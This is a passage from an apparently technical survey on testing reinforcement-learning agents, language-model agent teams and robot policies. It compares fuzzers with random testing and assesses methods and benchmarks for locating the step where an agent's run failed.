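4. Give a localization method the altered agent's failing and passing episodes, and record how far down its ranking the altered region first appears.

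Step 3 ensures that the planted change caused the failures and that they were avoidable. The benchmark should include faults whose effects appear only many steps later, because a method that always selects the last few states before a crash would otherwise score well. It should also report the scores of this method and a random ranking for comparison.

This design is weak because the planted fault has a sharp boundary, while a badly trained network may be slightly wrong over a wide range of states. A more realistic benchmark could use retrained mutants and find their bad decisions afterwards. From each state the mutant visits, the tester would run the simulator once with the mutant's action and once with the original policy's action, let the original policy finish both episodes, and repeat this if the environment is random. A good ranking should place the states where the mutant's action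 leads to more failures near the top.

This would take many more simulations, and the tester would also have to run it on sound agents trained with other seeds. These agents make some bad decisions too, and a state where they all choose as badly as the mutant gives the tester no information about the planted fault.

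## Do guided searches beat random testing?

Testers can compare search methods without planted faults by running them on the same agent and counting the failures each one finds. Every such comparison should include random testing, because a guided search that can't beat it isn't worth setting up. Two studies from the summer of 2026 include it, and their results for the fuzzer MDPFuzz conflict. MDPFuzz came first in all three tasks of one study, but in the other it needed almost five times as many tests as random testing to find a failure in CartPole.

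### Twelve hours per search

Kang and colleagues ran five fuzzers and random testing for 12 hours each and repeated every search five times. In MountainCar, they varied only the car's starting position. In BipedalWalker, they varied 15 numbers describing a two-legged robot and its terrain. In the driving simulator CARLA, they varied 63 numbers, including the positions of other vehicles. A "crash" in this study can also mean running out of time.

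The second policy, which was used to filter out unavoidable crashes, itself failed in 2.5% of random CARLA tests, so the CARLA counts probably leave out a few avoidable crashes. The quality-diversity search that includes MAP-Elites is called QDFuzz.

| Method | MountainCar, crashes | BipedalWalker, tests run | BipedalWalker, crashes | BipedalWalker, crashes per 1,000 tests | CARLA, crashes | CARLA, crashes per 1,000 tests |
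|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 | 444,764 | 8,026 | 18 | 157 | 66 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 359,301 | 11,945 | 33 | 291 | 152 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 131,919 | 7,330 | 56 | 195 | 90 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 100,906 | 1,050 | 10 | 188 | 79 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 87,379 | 1,000 | 11 | 140 | 63 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 7,413 | 97 | 13 | 77 | 38 |

Random testing beat four of the five fuzzers in MountainCar and BipedalWalker. MDPFuzz beat random testing in every environment, but by only 2% in MountainCar. In CARLA, it found an average of 134 more crashes than random testing, but its count had a standard deviation of about 160 across five repetitions, so the lead is less than two standard errors. G-Model led random testing by only 31 crashes in CARLA, but the evidence for its lead is better because its results varied much less between repetitions.

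CureFuzz started each BipedalWalker search with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 crashes every time. Kang and colleagues report that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds aggressively and ran out of them within four hours in MountainCar and eight in BipedalWalker. Both tools' low crash counts are therefore partly due to the searches ending early, and a tester could have restarted them with new seeds.

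### When guidance pays for itself

The number of crashes a search finds is the number of tests it runs multiplied by the share that crash. In BipedalWalker, QDFuzz's tests crashed the robot three times as often as random ones, but it ran less than a third as many, so it found slightly fewer crashes. With a simulator so slow that QDFuzz's own calculations added little to the running time, the same crash rate would have put it far ahead. CARLA is closer to that situation, since every method ran about 2,000 tests there and the crash rate mattered most.

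The result also depends on when the tester stops. Kang and colleagues measured the area under each method's curve of crashes against time, which gives more weight to crashes found early. In BipedalWalker, QDFuzz scored 54,275 and random testing 48,439, although random testing had found more crashes by the end, so QDFuzz must have been ahead for much of the 12 hours.

Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, worked out how much time guidance can take before it stops being worthwhile. They divide a program's inputs into groups in which either every input fails or every input passes. An ideal guided method tests one input from each group and never returns to a group, while random testing keeps hitting groups it has already tried. Suppose the goal is to try groups that together contain a share x of all inputs. Random testing gets there first, on average, if the ideal method's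 time per test is more than

```
1 / (e × x × (1 − x))   times that of random testing        e ≈ 2.718
```

For x = 0.9 this is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, even the ideal method must take less than 41 milliseconds per test to beat random testing. The result concerns how much of the input space the tests cover, so it applies only loosely to crash counts. But no real fuzzer is ideal, and some take far more than four times as long per test.

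### How many faults are 291 crashes?

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the trajectory differs. When states are continuous, nearly every crash counts as different. A car that hits the same wall from 50 slightly different starting positions adds 50 to the count.

Researchers who fuzz ordinary programs have measured how misleading such counts can be. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) took about 57,000 crashing inputs for one program, all "unique" by a common rule based on code coverage, and ran them on 812 successive versions of the program to see which repair stopped each crash. Nine repairs stopped nearly all the crashes, and three of the nine bugs caused about 98% of them. One fuzzer found significantly more crashes than another but only slightly more bugs, and the difference in bugs could have been due to chance. An agent has no such history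 of separate repairs, so a tester can't check its crashes this way.

Kang and colleagues instead grouped similar crashes into clusters, using measures from Bartlett and colleagues. They clustered the starting conditions and the agent's behaviour separately:

| Method | BipedalWalker, starts | BipedalWalker, behaviour | CARLA, starts | CARLA, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
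| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz's 291 CARLA crashes fall into two clusters of behaviour, while SeqDivFuzz's 77 fall into about eight. A developer would probably learn more from the 77. In BipedalWalker, however, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from varied starts but ended in much the same way. Random testing did well on diversity of behaviour in both tasks, although it doesn't select for it.

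These numbers are rough. No method scored below 2 in any task, probably because the clustering always produces at least two groups, so a method that scored 2 may have found only one kind of crash. If Kang and colleagues clustered each method's crashes separately, the scores also can't be compared directly across methods, because one method's two clusters could be broader than another's ten. Four BipedalWalker crashes give the clusters some support, since the two from one cluster were forward falls at low speed and the two from another were backward falls.

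Kang and colleagues also found that different methods had almost no crashing seeds in common, so they recommend combining methods. But if they compared exact starting states, two runs of random testing would also share almost no crashing seeds, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that the methods find different faults.

Mazouni and Gotlieb provide better evidence in their replication of MDPFuzz. They plotted the failures found by two fuzzers and by random testing on the same map. In four of seven tasks, all three methods found failures in much the same places. In CARLA and a cooperative navigation task, random testing found a wide range of failures, while the fuzzers mostly found clusters of failures that random testing had covered less well, so combining methods would help most in tasks like these two.

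### Starting where the task is hardest

Lin and colleagues measured how many tests each method needs to find its first failure. Their own method, which begins with the starts that look hardest, is called Prior Random Testing (PRT). It builds each new test one variable at a time:

1. Find the variable with the widest untested gap.
2. Choose a value near the middle of that gap, or near the end of the range if that is further from any earlier test.
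3. Keep only the earlier tests close to the new value, and repeat for the remaining variables.

Suppose a variable runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0.3 and 0.8. The middle of the gap, 0.55, is 0.25 from the nearest test, but 0 is 0.3 away, so the next value is close to 0. This rule makes PRT try the ends of each range early, which is where the hardest starts are in CartPole. In MountainCar, Lin and colleagues expected the hardest start to be near the bottom of the valley with no speed, so they rearranged the range to make PRT begin in the middle.

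PRT never uses the agent's rewards or even the results of earlier tests, so a tester could write out the whole list in advance. Over 20 repetitions, the average numbers of tests to the first failure were:

| Method | CartPole | LunarLander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
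| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

PRT needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. Smaller differences may be due to chance, because the average number of tests needed over 20 runs is uncertain by about 22%. Random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and MAP-Elites were therefore effectively tied in LunarLander, and PRT's lead over CureFuzz and MAP-Elites in Humanoid wasn't statistically significant.

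The rewards explain much of the pattern. MDPFuzz searches for starts that earn the agent less, but in CartPole every passing episode earns 500 points. A passing start on the edge of a failure region earns the same as the safest one, so the reward can't guide the search. In MountainCar, low-reward starts surround the failure region and guide MDPFuzz to it. PRT's assumed failure location was slightly off there, because the failures were to the right of the valley bottom.

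In LunarLander, the agent lands safely but earns low rewards from some starts in the middle of the range. These low rewards draw a reward-guided search away from the failures near one corner. This may also explain why fuzzing did no better than random testing in Mazouni and Gotlieb's LunarLander experiment, where the failures were concentrated in a similar corner.

MDPFuzz's 96 tests in MountainCar don't include the 2,000 randomly generated passing tests that Lin and colleagues first gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz. With these included, MDPFuzz needed about 2,096 tests, only slightly fewer than random testing. The agent failed in 56 of 100,000 random tests, so anyone collecting 2,000 random tests would have had a 67% chance of seeing a failure before the fuzzing began. In CartPole, the chance would have been 99%.

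### Blocks and points

To see where failures lie, Lin and colleagues took three tasks, CartPole, LunarLander and MountainCar, trained three agents with different algorithms for each task, and ran up to 100,000 tests on each agent. Blocks of failures appeared in the areas expected to be hard, whichever algorithm was used, so a tester who knows only the task can often guess where to start. PRT found the isolated, point-shaped failures only because it eventually spreads its tests everywhere.

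Some of those points may be small blocks. In CartPole's four dimensions, 100,000 evenly spread tests cover only about 18 values per variable, so a narrow block could contain only one test. The humanoid robot's starting states have 47 dimensions, and trying just two values of each would take about 140 trillion tests, so nobody can map its failures this way.

The shape of a failure region affects which search works best. When failing starting states are clustered together, a fuzzer that finds one can alter it slightly and make the agent fail again many times, but the same small changes to an isolated failing state find no further failures.

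*An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) examines how much a tester can gain from assumptions about the shape, size and orientation of failure regions. A simple calculation shows why spacing tests evenly has limited value. Suppose the failure region fills a share p of the input range and is equally likely to be anywhere. Each test then has a chance p of hitting it, so n tests have a total chance of at most n × p, however the tester spaces them. The average number of tests needed to hit the region therefore can't fall much below 1/(2p), half the average for random testing.

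For the CartPole agent, PRT needed only 63 tests, far fewer than 221, which is half of 442. Most of its advantage there must have come from concentrating tests in the hard areas. Lin and colleagues don't compare PRT with random testing restricted to those areas, which would be even simpler and might do nearly as well.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kang and colleagues counted all the crashes in 12 hours, while Lin and colleagues stopped at the first crash. Suppose a fuzzer needs 2,000 tests to find a failure, then finds another in every 20 tests nearby, while random testing finds one every 442 tests. After 2,000 tests, random testing has found four or five failures and the fuzzer only one. After 10,000, the fuzzer has found about 400 and random testing about 23. Testers should care about the first failure if they need to know whether an agent ever fails, and about the total if they need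 many examples for retraining.

The agents also differed greatly in how often they failed. Kang and colleagues' agents failed in 1.1% to 7.2% of random tests, so a fuzzer would soon hit a failure and could spend nearly all its time exploiting it. Lin and colleagues' agents failed in only 0.06% to 0.23% of random tests.

The two studies probably also used different versions of MDPFuzz. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, an MDPFuzz test took over six times as long as a random one in CartPole and about ten times as long in MountainCar. For the humanoid, measuring how unfamiliar a run is would have taken 553 seconds per test, so they switched that part off. In Kang and colleagues' study, an MDPFuzz test took 1.4 times as long as a random one in MountainCar and 1.2 times as long in BipedalWalker, so Kang and colleagues probably ran the coverage-free version from the corrected release.

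### A setting that hid collisions

A guided search can also appear to beat random testing because the testers measured its results differently. MORLOT, a 2023 method, uses reinforcement learning to control a pedestrian, the vehicle ahead and the weather while a self-driving system operates in the CARLA simulator. Its designers reported that it outperformed random testing. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found a setting in the code that changes how the program detects collisions.

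With the default setting, the program registered a collision only when the measured distance between two objects reached zero. In most real collisions it stopped slightly above zero, so random testing got no credit for them. MORLOT was unaffected, because its code used the collision sensors as well. Over 20 repetitions of four hours each, the average numbers of violations were:

| Route | MORLOT | Random, distance only | Random, with sensors |
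|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

MORLOT's advantage disappeared once both methods used the sensors. Giamattei and colleagues then redesigned the search to pursue one goal instead of six and replaced its table of values with a neural network, which doesn't need continuous states divided into bands. The new version beat random testing, so reinforcement learning can help here, but the original comparison wasn't evidence of that.

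### Retraining on the crashes

Crashes are more useful if they help repair the agent. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent separately on each method's crashes, then fuzzed each retrained agent for another 12 hours. They mixed 10,000 steps from crashes with 90,000 ordinary ones and sampled the crash steps ten times as often, so slightly more than half of the sampled steps came from crashes. They also ran each retrained agent on a fixed set of 1,000 random tests, of which the original agent had failed 1.6%.

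| Source of the crashes | Change in crashes found by the same method | Change in crashes found by random testing | Failure rate on the 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −8.1% | −8.1% | 2.6% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | 1.3% |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | 1.9% |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | 1.3% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | 1.7% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | 1.6% |

Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes seems to give the best repair when QDFuzz also does the checking. But in random testing, the retrained agent's failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. Kang and colleagues report that 1.5% of the tests were regressions, meaning that the retrained agent failed where the original had passed. Retraining therefore seems to have fixed about 12 of the original 16 failures and introduced 15 new ones. A net increase of three failures could easily be chance, but the 41.5% drop clearly isn't evidence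 that the robot falls less often in general.

The two checks that don't depend on the original fuzzer also conflict. After retraining on random crashes, the agent failed more often in the fixed tests, but 12 hours of random testing found fewer crashes. The fixed set has only 1,000 tests, and the 12-hour count depends on how many tests ran in that time, which the paper doesn't report for the retrained agents. The counts before retraining are also much lower than in the main experiment (2,418 instead of 7,330 for QDFuzz), and the paper doesn't explain why.

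Retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes repaired the agent most consistently. All six methods found fewer crashes in the retrained agent, although CureFuzz found only 2% fewer. SeqDivFuzz had found 85 crashes for this experiment, compared with MDPFuzz's 8,952, so the number of crashes a search finds does not reliably predict how useful they are for retraining.

### Predicting a crash that has already begun

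Kang and colleagues also used the crashes to train a classifier that predicts whether the walking robot is about to fall. The classifier was right in 93% to 100% of cases, even on crashes from fuzzers whose data it hadn't seen. A classifier that always answered "no crash" would have been right about 70% of the time, because 30% of the examples were crashes.

The classifier's task was probably easy. Its input was the last 25 steps of each run that crashed and 25 steps from a random point in each successful run. Many robots may already have been toppling during those last 25 steps, so the classifier could do well just by detecting a fall in progress. This would also explain why it worked across fuzzers, since falling robots look similar whichever fuzzer found them.

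A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. Researchers build runtime monitors to give early warnings, such as *SMARLA* (2023) and the monitor in *FMMDP* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026). A harder test of Kang and colleagues' classifier would measure its accuracy separately on 25-step windows that end 25, 50 and 100 steps before the fall.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in use, where crashes are much rarer than 30%. The classifier's false positive rate was often about 0.24%. If it checked the robot every 25 steps, it would make 12 checks in a successful 300-step run. In 1,000 random runs, about 16 would end in a fall, and the other 984 would produce about 28 false alarms.

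## Finding the step where a language-model agent or robot went wrong

An agent built on a language model works in steps, each usually a message or a call to a tool such as a web search. Its state at each step is its whole input, including the task, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. This input can be thousands of words long, and two runs of the same task almost never produce the same text. Counting exact states is therefore as useless as it was for CartPole, and text has no scale to divide into bands, so the tester first has to decide which steps from different runs count as the same action.

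### Rerunning the failed task

Famas, the method in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, uses a language model to do this grouping. It was designed in 2025 for teams of language-model agents that take turns, and it starts from one failed run:

1. Run the same task another 20 times. Some of these runs may succeed, because language models don't give the same output every time.
2. Split each log into chunks and have a language model rewrite every entry as an agent, an action and the resulting state.
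3. Sort the entries by agent, then have the model merge those that describe the same action and result in different words.
4. Count the failed and successful runs that contain each action, score every action in the original run, and report the one with the highest score.

In one case, a team of agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. One agent searched the web with a poor description at step 3, got the wrong results, and tried a similar search at step 21. A language model given the log attributed the failure to a step between these two, where another agent got a "file not found" error. Of four more runs of the task, two failed and two succeeded.

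The score is based on a formula called Kulczynski2. It averages the same two fractions that Ochiai combines: the share of failed runs that contain the action, and the share of runs containing the action that failed. Suppose the counts over the five runs are:

| Action | Failed runs with it (of 3) | Successful runs with it (of 2) | Kulczynski2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor web search | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
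| Making a plan | 3 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Looking for the missing file | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

The search ranks first, and the error message that misled the language model ranks last. Famas then adjusts the score:

```
suspiciousness = R × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

R = 1 + log(f) / log(1/0.9)     f = times the action occurs in the original run
K = Kulczynski2, where a run with n occurrences counts as 0.9^(n−1) instead of 1
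β = the action's share of everything its agent did in all runs
γ = the share of runs involving that agent that contain the action
```

The terms β and γ compare an action with the rest of its own agent's work, so that the actions of a rarely used agent can still rank high. R has a much larger effect. It is 1 for an action that occurs once, 7.6 for one that occurs twice and 11.4 for one that occurs three times, while the other terms together can't exceed 4. A repeated action will therefore usually outrank one that the agents took only once. This works well for finding failures where agents get stuck retrying the same thing, but a bad decision made only once is unlikely to rank first.

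### Accuracy and cost

The designers of Famas tested it on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. Teams that a program had assembled produced 126 of the runs, with at most about ten steps each. The other 58 came from a hand-built team called Magentic-One and were mostly much longer. The percentages of correct answers were:

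| Method | Agent, all runs | Action, all runs | Action, short runs | Action, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24% | 14% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 52% | 10% | 14% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, given the task's correct answer | 35% | 20% | 26% | 7% |
| Famas with Tarantula | 3% | 2% | 0% | 7% |
| Famas with Ochiai | 54% | 22% | 20% | 26% |
| Famas | 58% | 29% | 24% | 41% |

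Famas's lead in identifying actions came from the long runs. On the short ones, GPT-4o did slightly better when it had the correct answer, and random choice did only slightly worse. Tarantula did badly because many actions can tie for its top score, and such a tie counted as a miss. Most of Famas's advantage over the standard formulas came from its treatment of repeated actions. Without it, Famas identified 43 of the 184 actions instead of 54.

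The comparison with GPT-4o is probably uneven, because GPT-4o had to identify one step while Famas identifies a group of similar actions. In the dragon example, that group would include the searches at steps 3 and 21, so Famas could get credit without establishing which search came first. The results also need independent confirmation, since Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tried to reproduce Famas and three other methods but couldn't match the published figures.

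Famas took an average of 105 minutes per failure, with 38 for short runs and 248 for long ones. In the long runs, repeating the task took 136 minutes, and most of the rest went on rewriting the logs. A tester could save much of this time by using only five reruns, with which Famas still identified an average of 46 actions. However, some tasks, such as sending emails to customers, can't safely be repeated 20 times.

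### From a suspicious action to a faulty instruction

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, point out that multi-agent systems can rarely turn a diagnosis into an improvement. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), who earlier developed Famas, try to do this with SkillMorph, a method they present in *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*. It applies to agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Nobody can observe which sentence of a skill the agent followed, so SkillMorph ranks the agent's actions by how suspicious they are, then uses a language model to trace the top ten back to the text the agent had read.

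It uses an Ochiai-type score with three changes. It adds up the counts from different tasks, so that a problem peculiar to one task matters less. If an action in a successful run caused an error that the agent later repaired, that run counts as evidence against the action. After each revision of the skill, SkillMorph also multiplies an action's counts by a weight that depends on how they have changed:

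```
weight = 2 × (N_now + 1) / (N_now + N_before + 2)
```

The weight is 0.67 if the number of failing runs with an action falls from 3 to 1, and 1.33 if it rises from 1 to 3. SkillMorph therefore gives less weight to problems that the last revision seems to have reduced.

In one example, the skill explained how to build a type of server. On one task, the agent loaded a document through one connection to a temporary database and searched for it through another, where the document didn't exist. On a second task, its server kept running after the client disconnected. In both cases the agent had read the same reference file, which had no rule about either problem. After SkillMorph revised the skill, the agent passed both tasks, and it no longer made these mistakes on a third task that SkillMorph hadn't used.

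On new tasks from a benchmark of 49 software skills, the revised skills raised the share of successful attempts from 75.4% to 92.2%. This is a more practical test than checking agreement with an expert's label, because it measures whether the diagnosis helped fix something. But CAP-Evolve, an existing method that doesn't count actions this way, reached 89.4%, so most of the improvement was possible without the counting.

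### Two definitions of the failure step

To score a method, testers need to agree on which step is the right answer. Chen and colleagues define the failure step as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable:

```
failure step = smallest t such that every possible continuation after step t fails
```

This resembles the change from safe to unsafe that Jain and colleagues use in planning, except that the continuation must be one the same team of agents could produce. A better team may therefore be able to avoid a failure that is inevitable for another.

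An alternative definition is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The Who&When labels are close to this. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as marking the earliest step that introduced the error responsible for the failure.

The two definitions can give different answers for the same run. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of success after making its plan, and then:

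| Step | What happens | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A research agent invents a date | 45% |
| 6 | A checking agent approves the date | 2% |
| 9 | A writing agent submits the answer | 0% |

Under the rival definition, the run went wrong at step 4, because a correct date there would probably have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would choose step 6. In a similar case, they blame the checking agent because the team could still have recovered if that agent had done its job. A developer would want to know about both steps, since they are reasons to improve the research agent and the checking agent, respectively.

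Taken literally, though, the formal definition selects step 9. Failure isn't inevitable until the team submits its answer, because another agent might still notice the wrong date. A practical definition would need a threshold, such as a chance of success below 5%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60 reruns from the step being tested with no successes, by the same 3/n rule that applies to clean test runs.

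The rival definition can fail to select any step, because correcting one fatal mistake won't rescue a run that contains two, as with the agent whose route crossed two lava squares. Runs that no single correction would rescue may be common. One method that Chen and colleagues tested corrects a suspected step and continues the run from there, but checks only the next three steps. They chose this limit because many failures came from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction might not lead to success.

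### How often the best methods find it

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems that records what each agent read as well as what it wrote. A GPT-4o agent that could look through these logs named the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Its accuracy on steps fell to 17% when Chen and colleagues removed everything except the agents' outputs. With the full logs and the ability to rerun parts of the task, it found the right step in 33.3% of runs. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs, where accuracy was 8% for failure steps in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third.

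Later steps can look worse than the mistake that caused them, because they contain the error messages and failed retries. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues correct for this in a method called SOAP. A small language model reads the log, and SOAP scores each step by how unusual the model's internal activity is. It then passes part of that score back to earlier steps:

```
new score(i) = S(i) + g × (average of S(t) over later steps t,
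                           weighted by the model's attention from t to i)
```

Suppose a bad search scores 3 and the error message at the end of the run scores 5. If g is 0.6 and the error message is the only later step that draws on the search, the search's new score is 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6. The error message still scores 5 because nothing comes after it, so the search now ranks first. On short Who&When runs, this correction raised accuracy from 39% to 48%.

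Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, use a much simpler model. It represents each step by its words and short sequences of letters, and learns from labelled failures to rank the faulty step above the others. These are among the highest scores that the three teams report:

| Benchmark | Origin of the errors | Method | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Inserted by researchers | Duan and colleagues | 91% |
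| Who&When, short runs | Natural | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 48% |
| Who&When, short runs | Natural | Duan and colleagues | 37% |
| Who&When, long runs | Natural | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 34% |
| TraceElephant, all systems | Natural | Chen and colleagues, with reruns and the correct answer | 33% |
| TraceElephant, all systems | Natural | Duan and colleagues | 27% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the teams divided the data differently and gave their methods different information. SOAP's tests on the long runs used only 29 runs at a time, so one run changes the score by more than three points.

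The gap between 91% and the other scores is too large to explain this way. Inserted errors may be easier to recognise. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words in Who&When Pro, their model still found 87% of the errors. The model therefore hardly needed a step's content, and may have been detecting traces of the insertion in the wording or format. On agent frameworks that weren't in its training data, it was right in 49% of runs, no better than always choosing the last step, so the 91% is poor evidence that it could debug a new system.

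A developer may not need the exact step. On the short Who&When runs, the labelled step was among the model's top three choices 78% of the time. But these runs average about nine steps, so three random choices would include it 35% of the time.

### How far to trust the labels

Experts often disagree about which step was decisive. Chen and colleagues measured this among their three annotators with Krippendorff's alpha:

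```
alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)
```

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first round of labelling, it was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Two annotators would rarely pick the same step by chance in a run of 20 or more steps, so if any two different steps count as a full disagreement, an alpha of 0.64 means that the annotators chose different steps in roughly a third of cases. It isn't clear how many runs this figure covers, because the team says it divided the runs among the annotators.

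The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. This makes the labels more consistent, but it doesn't prove them correct. To check a label against the formal definition, someone would have to rerun the task many times from the chosen step and from the step before it.

Another problem with the Who&When labels is that the logs leave out what the agents read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of Who&When's 184 cases, a developer couldn't reliably locate the failure from the log.

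Experts working alone agree with each other about 60% of the time, so doubtful labels alone don't explain scores of around 30%. However, they make it hard to tell whether a method that scores 33% is better than one that scores 30%.

### Checking a robot's task one part at a time

A robot's state is easier to check, because a simulator can report directly whether a door is open or where an object is. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses this state information to locate failures of vision-language-action models. It has AI models break an instruction into parts and write a check for each one. For example, "Store the bottle of water in the fridge" is broken into opening the fridge, picking up the bottle, placing it in the fridge and closing the fridge. The first check that fails shows where the failure occurred.

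Valle and colleagues watched videos of 336 failed runs and noted the first part that went wrong. The generated checks identified the same part in 78% of the runs. They did so in all 96 runs from LIBERO_10, a set of household tasks, and in 70% of the 240 runs from a second set, RoboCasa Humanoid Tabletop.

In a preliminary analysis, the figure had been only 50%, mainly because two of the simulators' functions were inaccurate. One checked whether the robot had lifted an object by measuring the object's height above the ground, so an object resting on a table could count as lifted. The other incorrectly measured the distance between an object and the robot's hand. Valle and colleagues corrected both functions and repeated the experiment. The corrections were reasonable, but anyone who uses the method with a new simulator may start with similar errors and get results closer to 50%.

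The 78% also excludes failures that the checks missed. In RoboCasa, about 7% of the generated checks wouldn't run, and those that ran missed about 8% of the failures. If these problems are independent, the method would locate about 60% of RoboCasa failures overall.

Checking each part of a task can reveal failures that a check of the final state would miss. In some runs, the robot left a bottle outside a cabinet, and the closing door then pushed it in. The final state was correct, but the robot hadn't placed the bottle. But in 48 runs of another task, the object passed the placement check and then bounced out of its container. Valle and colleagues blame unrealistic physics in the simulator, but a check that needs to pass only once would also miss a real object that rolled out.

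The first failed check may also come after the mistake. If the robot picks up a bottle with a weak grip and drops it on the way to the fridge, the check for picking it up passes and the check for placing it fails. A developer who relied on the failed check would then work on the robot's placing instead of its grip.

### Looking inside the robot's policy

Suppose a robot closes its gripper just short of a bowl. It may have misjudged where the bowl was or closed the gripper too early, and the two mistakes look the same on video. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish them by examining activity inside the policy's network.

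The MIND method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the policy's internal activity as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. MIND names a feature "gripper near the bowl", for example, only if the gripper is near the bowl almost every time the feature is active. If the feature for "about to close the gripper" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports that the policy chose to close the gripper too early.

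To check that the policy acts through these features, the researchers forced single features to a high value while the OpenVLA policy ran. For 12 of 14 types of movement, the share of steps in which the arm made the named movement rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between a feature and a movement.

MIND then combines the recent history of all the named features into one score and raises an alarm when the score stays high. The score is a weighted sum, so a tester can see how much each feature contributed. On another policy, π0.5, the named features separated failing from successful runs with an AUC of 0.991, versus 0.988 for the raw internal activity, and gave half as many false alarms.

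A high AUC shows that MIND can recognise a failing run, but it may still place the mistake too late. Its training data marks a failure as starting when the robot last drops the object, or when a set share of successful runs would already have reached the stage that this run never reaches, whichever is earlier. The second rule sets a deadline, so the bad decision may have come well before it.

The diagnosis is also less certain than the alarm. A feature's name must apply nearly every time the feature is active, but the feature may often be inactive when the name applies. So an inactive "gripper near the bowl" feature is only weak evidence about where the policy located the bowl. A tester could check the diagnosis by restarting the failed run shortly before the gripper closed, suppressing the feature for closing the gripper, and seeing whether the robot then reaches the bowl.
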